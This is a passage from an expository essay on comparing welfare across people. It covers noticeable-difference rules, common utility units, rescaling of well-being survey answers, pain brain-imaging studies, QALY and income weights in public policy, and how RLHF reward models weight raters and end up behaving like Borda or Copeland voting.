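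The rule often gives sensible results. A disabled driver notices every hundred metres between the parking space and the door, and a poor person notices the price of a loaf while a rich person does not. The rule does less well when a connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur gets the better bottle because he notices many differences between the two. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, so giving her some may be better over a longer period, much as Thompson argued about education. But if she can't learn, the rule still gives the connoisseur the good wine, even if he is only better at telling wines apart.

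### A common unit without a common amount

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for the outside standard that Ann's and Bo's scales lack. They consider a rule φ that changes any situation x by any amount t, such as adding £t to everyone's income. The rule must be consistent, so that adding t and then s is the same as adding t + s. It is a unit for a person's utility u if

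u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

wherever the change is possible. A set of utility functions is *interpersonally comparable* if the same rule is a unit for all of them.

Some sets of utilities do not meet the definition. If Ann and Bo have the same preferences but her utility is the logarithm of his, no rule can raise both at the same steady rate. The definition can therefore identify sums that mix units. Caradonna and Raines describe three households facing two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Economists often measure each household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. Adding up these incomes favours one reform, but in this case the incomes have no common unit. Once the utilities are rescaled to have one, their sum favours the other reform.

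Their main theorem on aggregation is that a planner with comparable utilities must rank options by the unweighted sum of those utilities if the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and independence, and stays the same when the common unit or anyone's zero changes. The proof follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation of the sum from unit comparisons. The new part is the explanation of where such comparisons could come from.

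But the same preferences usually allow many common units. The earlier project gives Ann $100 and costs Bo, who is much poorer, $60. If each of them cares only about his or her own income, one possible rule adds $t to both incomes. The utilities then equal the incomes, and the project is an improvement. Another rule raises both incomes by the same percentage. The utilities are then the logarithms of income, and Bo's loss outweighs Ann's gain, as in the earlier table. Both sets of utilities are interpersonally comparable in Caradonna and Raines's sense.

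We can even choose a rule that adds $1 to the Brahmin's income for every $10 it adds to the untouchable's. These gains count as one unit each by definition, so a dollar to the Brahmin counts ten times as much as a dollar to the untouchable. A common unit therefore shows that the planner's sums are coherent, but not that a unit is the same amount of welfare for everyone. Caradonna and Raines do not claim otherwise, and they say the planner needs further economic or moral grounds to choose between the units.

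When the options are lotteries, rules that looked like rival theories of justice differ only in the unit they treat as equal for everyone. Suppose Ann and Bo both prefer larger prizes but differ in their attitude to risk. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, the sum is relative utilitarianism. Shifts between other prizes give Harsanyi's sum with different weights. If the unit instead scales up the chances of everything above the worst prize in the same proportion, the comparable utilities are logarithms. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying people's gains over the worst prize, a rule named after John Nash. When people's preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures of them are the only possibilities.

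### The utility monster and its mirror image

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Maximising total welfare seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Normalisation prevents this by limiting how much one person can count.

It also limits how much a person's stakes can count, even when they really are higher than other people's. Suppose a monster could gain 1,000 units of welfare by eating a hundred people's loaves, and each of those people would lose 1 unit. In another town, a treatment would give a patient 90 units, and a hundred taxpayers would each lose 0.1. On the whole-life scale in the last column, the monster's life spans 100,000 units and everyone else's 100.

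| | Gain and total loss in welfare | Zero-one, this choice only | Zero-one, whole lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | 1,000 against 100 | 1 against 100 | 0.01 against 1 |
| Patient | 90 against 10 | 1 against 100 | 0.9 against 0.1 |

If the scale covers only this choice, the zero-one rule gives neither the patient nor the monster extra weight, because each has one option at 0 and one at 1. The whole-life scale does better, because it distinguishes a person in terrible trouble from one who feels everything more strongly.

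But some people may actually feel certain things more strongly than others do. Suppose a nerve disorder makes Bo's pains ten times as intense as Ann's, so that his welfare ranges over 1,000 units and hers over 100. If both ranges are scaled to the same length, a drug that spares him 100 units of pain counts for no more than one that spares her 10. Someone who cares about suffering should object to discounting Bo's pain this way, but without the discount the monster gets the loaves. Counting noticeable differences gives Bo's pain more weight if he notices more steps of pain, but it also gives more weight to the pleasure of a monster that notices more steps of pleasure.

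Whether the discount is a mistake depends on what normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues separate three possible aims. Equal scales might describe how people's utilities really compare. They might deliberately depart from the true comparison so that nobody has too much influence. Or, if there is no true comparison, they might be a way to reach a fair agreement. The three writers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on the first aim, at least for moral theories.

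Hausman provides the best case for the first answer, that normalisation measures something real. If people's welfare is only how far up their own rankings they are, Bo's disorder cannot make his whole scale longer, because the extra length would not represent any welfare. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues think their own rules show that Hausman was wrong to call the zero-one rule the only possible one, but he never denied that other formulas exist. He would object that equal variance can put two people at different heights when both have everything they want. A less ambitious defence treats equal ranges as a guess, like Bentham's presumption of equal capacity. On this view, we should revise the guess once a doctor finds out about Bo's disorder.

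The other answer is that normalisation shares out influence. This explains range voting well, since people score the options on a fixed scale and nobody asks whether one voter's 10 represents more welfare than another's. Citizens bound by a common decision may be owed an equal say even if some of them feel more strongly than others. The doctor's finding is then no more a reason to change the scale than to give Bo a second vote.

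The second answer is easier to defend because it does not depend on Hausman's narrow view of welfare, which he rejects, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a council picks b in the first example because b has the largest normalised total, it can claim that it gave Ann and Bo an equal say, but not that b does them the most good. If the choice is about painkillers, the council still has to explain to Bo why an equal say is what it owes him.

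## Evidence from reported well-being and pain, and the weights used in public policy, 1990 to 2026

If Bo says his pain is worse than Ann's, a council can at least ask both to rate their pain. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, note that doctors ask patients for such ratings, and that Britain's statistics office asks hundreds of thousands of people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Two people can choose the same number and mean different things by it, so using the same eleven numbers doesn't guarantee the common scale that economists had given up on. Measurement can help researchers find out how people use the numbers and whether their answers match anything outside the survey.

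### Shifted and stretched scales

Suppose Ann and Bo both rate their lives 7 out of 10. Bo's scale may be shifted relative to Ann's, so that he rates everything two points higher than she does and his 7 describes a life she would call a 5. Or his scale may be stretched, so that he uses the whole range from 0 to 10 while Ann stays between 4 and 8. A shift distorts only comparisons of levels, while a stretch also distorts comparisons of gains and losses.

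Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, write a person's answer on a scale from 0 to 100 as

answer = c + shift + stretch × (w − c),

where w is the answer that people would give on average in that person's situation, and c is the point around which scales stretch. (They also allow for random errors.) They put c at about 60 and estimate that 95 per cent of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. Imagine that Ann is at 0.4 and Bo at 1.6, that neither has a shift, and that both move from a situation worth 60 on the average scale to one worth 80. Ann's answer rises from 60 to 68, and Bo's from 60 to 92. Going by the raw answers, he has gained four times as much as she has.

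Differences in how people use a rating scale affect any sum or average of ratings, including the scores people give to pieces of writing. If a policy takes 20 points of well-being from Ann and gives Bo 10, both measured on the average scale, her answer falls by 8 and his rises by 16. Average reported well-being goes up, although the corrected total falls by 10. Economists who follow the same people for years often compare each answer with that person's own average. This corrects for people who consistently answer higher or lower than others, but not for people who spread their answers over a wider or narrower range.

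### Asking everyone about the same thing

To measure shifts and stretches, researchers need questions that everybody should answer the same way. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Ann and Bo both rate themselves 7, but Ann rates a woman with mild backache 8 and Bo rates her 5. Ann has placed herself below the woman, and Bo has placed himself above her. In King's best-known example, Chinese respondents reported having more say in their government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

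The method assumes that everyone pictures the same situation when reading a vignette, and that people rate invented lives by the standard they apply to their own. Benjamin and colleagues report that the economist Angus Deaton and others doubted this. Readers may differ in how much they sympathise with the woman, or may imagine the rest of her life as being like their own. If Bo is lonely and imagines that she is too, his 5 reflects her loneliness as well as her backache.

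Benjamin and colleagues therefore added questions unrelated to anyone's life. In 2022 they surveyed Americans on MTurk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept the 3,358 respondents who passed their quality checks. Each respondent answered 18 calibration questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100. Half the questions were vignettes, and the other half asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. If Bo rates a grey circle 75 and Ann rates it 55, they probably use the slider differently, though one of them may have a dimmer screen.

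People who gave higher numbers to circles and lines also tended to report higher well-being, but the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation between how widely people spread their answers on the two kinds of question was also 0.12. When vignettes replaced the circles and lines, these correlations were 0.39 and 0.46. Some of that difference may be spurious, because the survey told respondents to imagine that anything the vignette didn't mention was the same as in their own lives.

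The estimated differences between people are large. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in shift answers about 8 points higher than average. Age, income, education and the other characteristics in the survey account for only 7 per cent of the variance in shifts and 14 per cent of the variance in stretches, so most of the differences are between people who are alike in these characteristics.

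Checks with body height and weight suggest that the correction works. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. If the two had corresponded perfectly, the standardised slope between them would have been 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

The correction barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and income, marriage or unemployment, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also reduced estimated inequality in well-being, measured by variance, by more than half, though about four fifths of that reduction came from allowing for random error. The sample does not represent the American population, and The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) describes the paper as an interim version.

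Some people use only a few prominent answers, such as 0, 5 and 10, which is a difference in scale use that is neither a shift nor a stretch. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this, and that allowing for it helps explain why education had seemed to add little or nothing to life satisfaction in studies that controlled for income.

Even a perfect correction would not resolve Jevons's doubt. Ann and Bo can both see what a completely black circle looks like, but the ends of the happiness slider are labelled only "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible". Bo's highest possible level may contain ten times as much happiness as Ann's, and no calibration question would reveal the difference. Benjamin and colleagues call the corrected answers "common-scale" well-being and avoid the word "true", because that would need further philosophical assumptions. Their method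 is useful because it translates Bo's numbers into the average person's numbers, but it cannot show that equal numbers stand for equal amounts of welfare.

### Do the numbers predict what people do?

Kaiser and Oswald checked satisfaction ratings against behaviour. Someone who leaves a job, a home or a partner was presumably dissatisfied, so ratings that mean something should predict who leaves. They used a sample of about 700,000 from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia, and compared satisfaction in one year with whether people moved house, separated from a partner, changed jobs or went into hospital in the next.

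In 9 of the 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the event better than a set of social and economic variables, such as income, education and family size. For British job changes, the score explained 4.4 per cent of the variance and the other variables explained 2 per cent. The figures were much closer for Australian separations, at 19.3 and 19.1 per cent. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily as satisfaction rose, with some curvature.

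This is good evidence that people don't pick their numbers at random. It also suggests that the steps on one person's scale are roughly equal in size, provided that the chance of leaving is proportional to how dissatisfied people feel. But it is weak evidence about comparisons between people, such as whether Ann's 4 is as bad as Bo's, because the main regressions compare each respondent with his or her own average. They show that Ann is more likely to leave in a year when she says 4 than in a year when she says 7.

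### Can relabelling reverse a result?

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, the distances between the answers would still be in question. In the example below, people in two towns say whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
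| Town A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Town B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both sets of numbers keep the answers in the same order, but Town B has the higher average happiness on one and Town A on the other. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that nearly all comparisons of average happiness can be reversed by changing the numbers in this way.

A common remedy is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and to estimate its mean and variance from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this does not settle which group is happier on average unless the two variances are exactly equal. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2, so A is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness u with e^u keeps everyone in the same order and fits the answers equally well, but it changes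 the average of a group with mean μ and variance σ² to e^(μ + σ²/2). The averages become 2.7 for A and 3.7 for B, so B is now the happier group.

Bond and Lang applied such transformations to nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them. The replications in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* include the effects of marriage, children and disability, the apparent decline in women's happiness, and the "Easterlin paradox", the claim that countries do not become happier as they grow richer. Bond and Lang also tested the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

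One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. The median person in Town A is pretty happy and the median person in Town B is very happy, and this remains true under any relabelling that keeps the order. But a median depends only on how levels of happiness rank, not on how miserable the unhappy 40 per cent of Town B are, so it cannot replace an average if we want to maximise total welfare.

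Two other economists, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, have proposed using response times to estimate differences in happiness between people who give the same answer, as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) describe in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. People tend to answer faster when they are far from the border between two answers, so someone who ticks "very happy" at once is probably happier than someone who hesitates before ticking it. The method assumes that speed depends on happiness in a similar way for everyone.

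Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unevenly a relabelling must space the answers before it reverses a result. Their measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The ranking of the two towns reverses once "pretty happy" counts as more than 2.2. At 2.2, the gaps are 60 and 40 per cent of the scale, which gives a score of 0.2. The labels 1, 2.5 and 3 score 0.5.

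In their own experiments, people departed only slightly from equal gaps between points on the scale, and extreme departures were rare. They then reproduced 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with over 28,000 estimated effects. A plausible relabelling of the scale could reverse the sign of about 25 per cent of these effects. Allowing any relabelling that kept the order raised the share to about 60 per cent. Bond and Lang were therefore right that the problem is widespread, but most published effects keep their sign under the relabellings that are likely given how people actually use the scale.

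The sizes of effects are much less secure than their signs. Unemployment nearly always goes with lower life satisfaction and income with higher, but the ratio between the two effects can vary a great deal even under plausible relabelling of the answers. A government needs this ratio to say how much money would make up for losing a job. All of these calculations concern the spacing of the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat whether one person's 6 means the same as another's as a separate question.

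### The same heat, different pain

Researchers studying pain can apply the same stimulus to everyone, which researchers studying life satisfaction cannot do. Coghill, McHaffie and Yen (2003), in *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain*, did this with people in a brain scanner. According to Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Brain Imaging Confirms that People Feel Pain Differently* (2003), a device heated a patch of skin on the leg of each of 17 healthy volunteers to 120°F (49°C). On a ten-point scale, the least sensitive person rated the pain at about 1 and the most sensitive at almost 9.

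People who gave high pain ratings also showed more activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps to locate a stimulus and register its intensity, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in how unpleasant pain feels. Activity in the thalamus, which passes signals from the spinal cord to the cortex, differed little between people who gave high and low ratings. Robert Coghill concluded that similar signals probably reach people's brains but lead to different experiences there, and that doctors should let patients' reports guide treatment.

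This match between pain ratings and brain activity suggests that sensitive people do not merely choose bigger numbers, because a habit of speech is unlikely to affect activity in the somatosensory cortex. But we can conclude that a person with twice the activity feels more pain only if we assume that the same activity accompanies the same amount of pain in different brains. Researchers cannot test this assumption with scans, because they learned which regions matter for pain by asking people how much it hurt. Kaiser and Oswald make the same point about attempts to locate happiness in the brain. The assumption is reasonable for members of one species, but Robbins's remark about blood tests applies to it.

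The match between people's pain ratings and their brain activity has not held up well. In a larger study with Coghill as the senior researcher, *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied heat of 48°C to 101 people, whose pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. They found no relation between a person's rating and their brain activity. The ratings had a correlation of 0.002 with a pattern of brain activity that other researchers had developed as a signature of pain.

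The scanner could detect the effect of a one-degree difference in heat within the same person. It also showed that brain activity was related to how loud different people found a sound. The 2003 comparison used six very sensitive and six insensitive people, and Hoeppli and colleagues suggest that its result may have been due to the small sample.

They still think the ratings reflect real differences in pain. The sensitive, moderate and insensitive groups did not differ in anxiety, depression or other traits that might affect their ratings. The sensitive group could also detect smaller temperature increases above 43°C than the insensitive group could. This makes it less likely that they were just exaggerating, but people can notice small differences without feeling more pain, as the wine tasters showed. In *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of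 pain intensity*, Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025) found in recordings from 633 people that fluctuations in brain activity correlate with how well a person tells pains apart, which also doesn't establish how much pain that person feels.

*Individual variability in brain representations of pain*, by Hoeppli and colleagues, suggests that different brains may produce pain in different ways. In scans of 404 people, the activity that best predicted a person's pain was fairly similar across people in regions that handle sensation and movement, but varied more in parts of the prefrontal cortex. If so, equal activity need not mean equal pain, and comparing people's pain from scans is less safe than it seemed in 2003. For now, doctors have better grounds for relying on a patient's own report than on a scan.

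### What public bodies count equally

Governments have to choose which treatments to fund and which regulations to adopt before anyone settles these questions, so they use conventions. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To value the states in between, researchers ask the public how much life they would give up to avoid them. If people judge ten years with a bad back to be as good as seven in full health, each year with a bad back counts as 0.7.

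A QALY counts the same whoever gains it, so the measure gives equal weight to years of healthy life, not to amounts of welfare. It does not weight people equally, because saving a child may gain seventy healthy years and saving a pensioner only ten. Like a normalisation, the scale gives everyone's year of full health the same value, whether or not the person enjoys life. Bo's nerve disorder affects the calculation only if he reports a worse category of pain than Ann, and the value of that category is based on the public's answers rather than his own.

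Under this convention, extending a disabled person's life can count for less. If ten more years in full health count as 10, ten more years with a lasting condition valued at 0.7 count as only 7, although both people may want to live just as much. Partly for this reason, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the American health programme for older people, from using such a measure as a threshold for what it will cover. NICE has kept the QALY but since 2022 has multiplied the gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. In effect, this replaces equal weighting per unit with a form of priority for these worse-off patients.

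The UK Treasury also lets departments count reported well-being directly. Its 2021 guidance values one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. Every point counts equally, whether someone rises from 3 to 4 or from 8 to 9, and whether they use most of the scale or only a small part of it. In a large programme, many of the differences in how people use the scale should cancel out, since Benjamin and colleagues found that they have little to do with age or income. The £13,000 figure is harder to defend, because it depends on the kind of ratio that Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be very sensitive to relabelling the scale.

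Most cost-benefit analysis adds up money instead, and like the compensation test it counts a pound or a dollar equally whoever gains it. To correct for this, an analyst can multiply each person's gains and losses by

(median income ÷ person's income)^η,

where η says how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. With η = 0 every dollar counts the same, and η = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. The Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, the Green Book, used 1.3 in its 2022 edition. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, let agencies apply such weights and suggested 1.4. The last column of the table returns to the project that gave Ann, with an income of $200,000, $100 and cost Bo, with $20,000, the equivalent of $60.

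| η | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income | Gain Ann needs to outweigh Bo's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | $600 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.41 | about $1,200 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.38 | about $1,500 |

The project passes only if η is at or near 0. Income weights are meant to weight each unit of welfare equally. They do this by assuming that everyone with the same income gains the same from another pound, which is a numerical version of Bentham's presumption of equal capacity.

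The Green Book's value for η, 1.3, rests partly on reported happiness. It comes from work by Richard Layard and colleagues, who in 2008 compared people's incomes with their answers to happiness questions in more than fifty countries. If people become reluctant to give higher scores as they near the top of the scale, their answers will level off as income rises even if their happiness does not, and the estimate of η will be too high. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that Andrew Oswald warned of this in 2008, although his own evidence suggested that people use scales almost linearly.

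The American experiment with income weights was short. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but add up the dollars without weights. American agencies still generally put the same value on preventing a death whatever the person's income, although poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. In analysing a single safety rule, an agency may therefore count people equally when it values the deaths avoided but count dollars equally when it adds up the costs.

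## How pooled reward models weight their raters, 2017 to 2026

Companies that build conversational AI systems also merge many people's judgments into one number. They start with a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It can write fluently and still give useless or dangerous answers. It is hard to define a good answer but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better, so developers pay raters to compare answers and train the model on their choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2017.

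Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the method's usual three stages. First, the language model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Second, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Third, the developers train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the first-stage model.

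### From choices to scores

The reward model is often a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it produces a single number instead of text. To get from choices to numbers, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

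If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 makes it 88. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the chance, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. This means minimising the loss

L = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

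The formula has no term for who made each choice. If Ann makes 300 comparisons and Bo makes 100, her judgments together have three times the weight of his. Suppose every comparison is between a short answer and a long one, and Ann always picks the short one while Bo always picks the long one. The best fit then predicts that short answers win 75 per cent of the time, which makes their score 1.1 higher. If Bo had made 300 comparisons too, the scores would be equal.

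A rater's weight is therefore their share of the labels, and their weight on a particular subject is their share of the labels on that subject. People are weighted equally only if they all label the same amount. Even then, units of welfare aren't weighted equally, because a choice between two jokes counts as much as a choice between a safe and a dangerous dose of a medicine. A developer who wanted to weight people equally could divide each term in the training loss by the number of comparisons its rater made.

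Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Liu and colleagues explain that DPO maximises the same Bradley-Terry likelihood but scores each answer by how much more probable training has made it. The sum over comparisons is the same, so raters' weights don't change.

### One scale and one level of noise

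The standard model avoids comparing Ann's scale with Bo's by assuming that they share one. Liu and colleagues point out that it treats all raters as having the same underlying preferences. If Ann and Bo choose differently, the difference counts as chance variation in the model. That is reasonable for questions of fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rater asks who the president of South Africa is. One system answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. A rater who preferred the first answer would probably have made a mistake. But two people can disagree about how an assistant should discuss abortion without either having misread the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting a single score to such disagreements goes beyond estimation, because it settles whose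 view prevails.

The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the scale of the random error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model in which that scale can be any positive number, and the formula results only when the scale is 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives each rater a separate utility function but, for simplicity, still uses an error scale of 1 for all of them.

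This choice determines the unit of each person's utility. Suppose that Ann, when asked repeatedly, prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time, and Bo prefers B to A 60 per cent of the time. With an error scale of 1, her utilities for the two answers differ by 2.2 and his by 0.4, so her preference counts as more than five times as strong. One unit is the difference in utility at which a person picks the answer with the higher utility 73 per cent of the time. This is close to the usual 75 per cent threshold for a just noticeable difference (jnd), so adding up such utilities would roughly follow Argenziano and Gilboa's "one person, one jnd" and share its difficulties.

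Other researchers see Bo's inconsistency as a fault. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each answer one score for all raters but multiply each difference in scores by a number β, which they interpret as the rater's reliability or expertise. A rater with a high β usually picks the answer with the higher score, while one with a β of 0 picks at random. If Bo agreed with Ann about A and B but chose less consistently, he might care less than she does, or he might be less careful. The formula contains only the product of β and the difference in scores, so we can't tell which is true from his choices alone.

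### Does consistency measure strength of preference?

How consistently a rater chooses may not reflect how strongly she cares about the choice. A rater who mildly prefers British spelling may choose it every time, while one who desperately wants the correct dose of a medicine may choose erratically because she cannot tell which dose is correct.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of inconsistency by their likely causes:

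- A rater who answers the same question differently at different times may have no real opinion.
- If the answer changes with the wording of the question, the rater may be forming a preference on the spot.
- If it changes when the two options swap places, the rater may be misunderstanding the task or doing just enough to get through it.
- Conflicting answers to related questions may mean that the rater has no opinion, or that he has real values which he has not yet worked out.

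Inconsistency clearly means a weak preference only when the rater has no opinion. Treating all inconsistency as weak preference would give less weight to people who take a hard moral question seriously and keep changing their minds about it.

Repeated questions help, but a rater usually has to answer many of them before they reveal much about that person. In *Video2World* (2026), people compared interactive worlds that AI coding agents had built from videos. Each rater unknowingly got one comparison twice, at least eight questions apart, and the two answers matched in 8 of 12 cases. One repeat per person can't show whether a changed answer came from a close call or a lapse of attention. To test properly whether raters choose more consistently when they care more, researchers would need separate evidence of how much they care, such as how much pay they would give up to have their preferred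 answer win.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When raters really disagree, the pooled fit follows an old voting rule. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Raters always choose according to their rankings, and every pair comes up equally often. The table compares the raters' choices with the predictions of the best-fitting scores, which are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

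| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest fitted score, although a majority prefers A to B. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen alternative. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it scores 0.6. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it scores 0.7. C wins 40 per cent against A and none against B, so it scores 0.2. The fitted scores rank the answers in the same order.

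They always do if the reward model can give each answer any score it likes and there is enough data. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in A's score makes no difference to the total. The slope of the loss as A's score changes is proportional to

Σ [predicted share for A against z − actual share for A against z],

summed over the alternatives z. This must be zero, so the average share that the scores predict for A equals the share it actually wins. In the table, 42 and 78 add up to 120, as do 60 and 60. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted share against any given opponent, and so a higher average. Ordering answers by score is therefore the same as ordering them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023)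 applied the result to human feedback.

B beats A because the 40 per cent put C between them, which the Borda count treats as a sign of a stronger preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same case with five people choosing a colour, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. B may still be the right choice if the minority has much more at stake than the majority. But the rankings don't show how much anyone has at stake, so the fit can also give too little weight to a few people whose stakes are very high.

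Nobody in the example ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this could partly explain why some models seem like a "safe average", even without explicit safety training.

The last stage of training can enlarge a small lead in score. In the idealised case, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(k·r), where r is its score and k measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely. With k = 1, the model gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With k = 10, it gives B over 95 per cent of the time and C practically never, so users would rarely see A even though most raters prefer it to B.

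### When one formula has to score every answer

A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text rather than setting each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires unrestricted scores, and studies what happens when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitted model can then rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, and the weights that best fit large disagreements elsewhere may reverse a unanimous judgment about two very similar answers.

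Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated such a case with six answers and two groups containing 60 and 40 per cent of the raters. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of runs in which the fitted model reversed a unanimous preference rose to 100 per cent. The example is contrived, since two of the answers are almost identical, and many reward models learn their features along with the weights. But it shows that pooled scores can violate even the weak Pareto principle, which a rule can satisfy without comparing different people's welfare.

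Adding features does not let a reward model fit circular preferences. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cal have the preferences from the discussion of Arrow, so that x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two to one. To predict the first two results, the model would have to score x 0.69 above y, and y 0.69 above z. It would then predict that x beats z by four to one, but x loses to z by two to one. The best compromise is to give all three the same score and predict a tie for each pair. Dong and colleagues show that a model with too few features avoids such contradictions only because it cannot distinguish some of the answers, and that richer features expose more contradictions.

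### Taking the majority's answer first

Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent systems, developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many of the others they beat in a majority vote. If A beats B and C by majority, and B beats C, the training data contain only wins for A over both others and for B over C, so the reward model learns the order A, B, C.

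If 40 per cent of raters prefer B to A, their judgments reduce A's score in the pooled data. If developers keep only majority labels, a 60 to 40 split looks the same as unanimity, and raters who are always in the minority have no influence. Ignoring the minority makes sense if they are mistaken about a fact, but is hard to justify if they have different values. *Video2World* kept all 243 judgments instead of only the majority's choices, which mattered because the three raters agreed on the better option in only 31 of 81 comparisons.

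Often only one rater compares each pair of answers. According to Dong and colleagues, Jiancong Xiao and others showed in 2025 that reward learning then respects pairwise majorities, but the majority is that one rater's choice. Each answer wins either all or none of its comparisons with another, so counting wins and averaging win rates give the same result. If the raters are drawn at random from the population in the example, the label for A and B will match the minority's preference 40 per cent of the time.

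### Answers that say the same thing

The Borda score of an answer depends on which other answers it is compared with. A language model that produces candidates for raters often gives the same answer several times in different words. Suppose it produces one version of A, one of C and four of B, and that raters are evenly split between any two versions of B. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. Each version of B wins 40 per cent against A, 50 per cent against each of the other three versions of B, and 100 per cent against C. That averages 58 per cent, so A now has the highest score. Adding a second version of C would raise the average for each version of B to 65 per cent and put B ahead again.

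More generally, B scores higher than A in this example whenever versions of C make up more than a fifth of the candidates. The result can therefore change with how often the language model produces versions of C, even if no rater's preferences change. Duplicating an option had a similar effect under the equal-variance rule. Majority labels would avoid the problem here, because A beats every version of B and C by 60 to 40.

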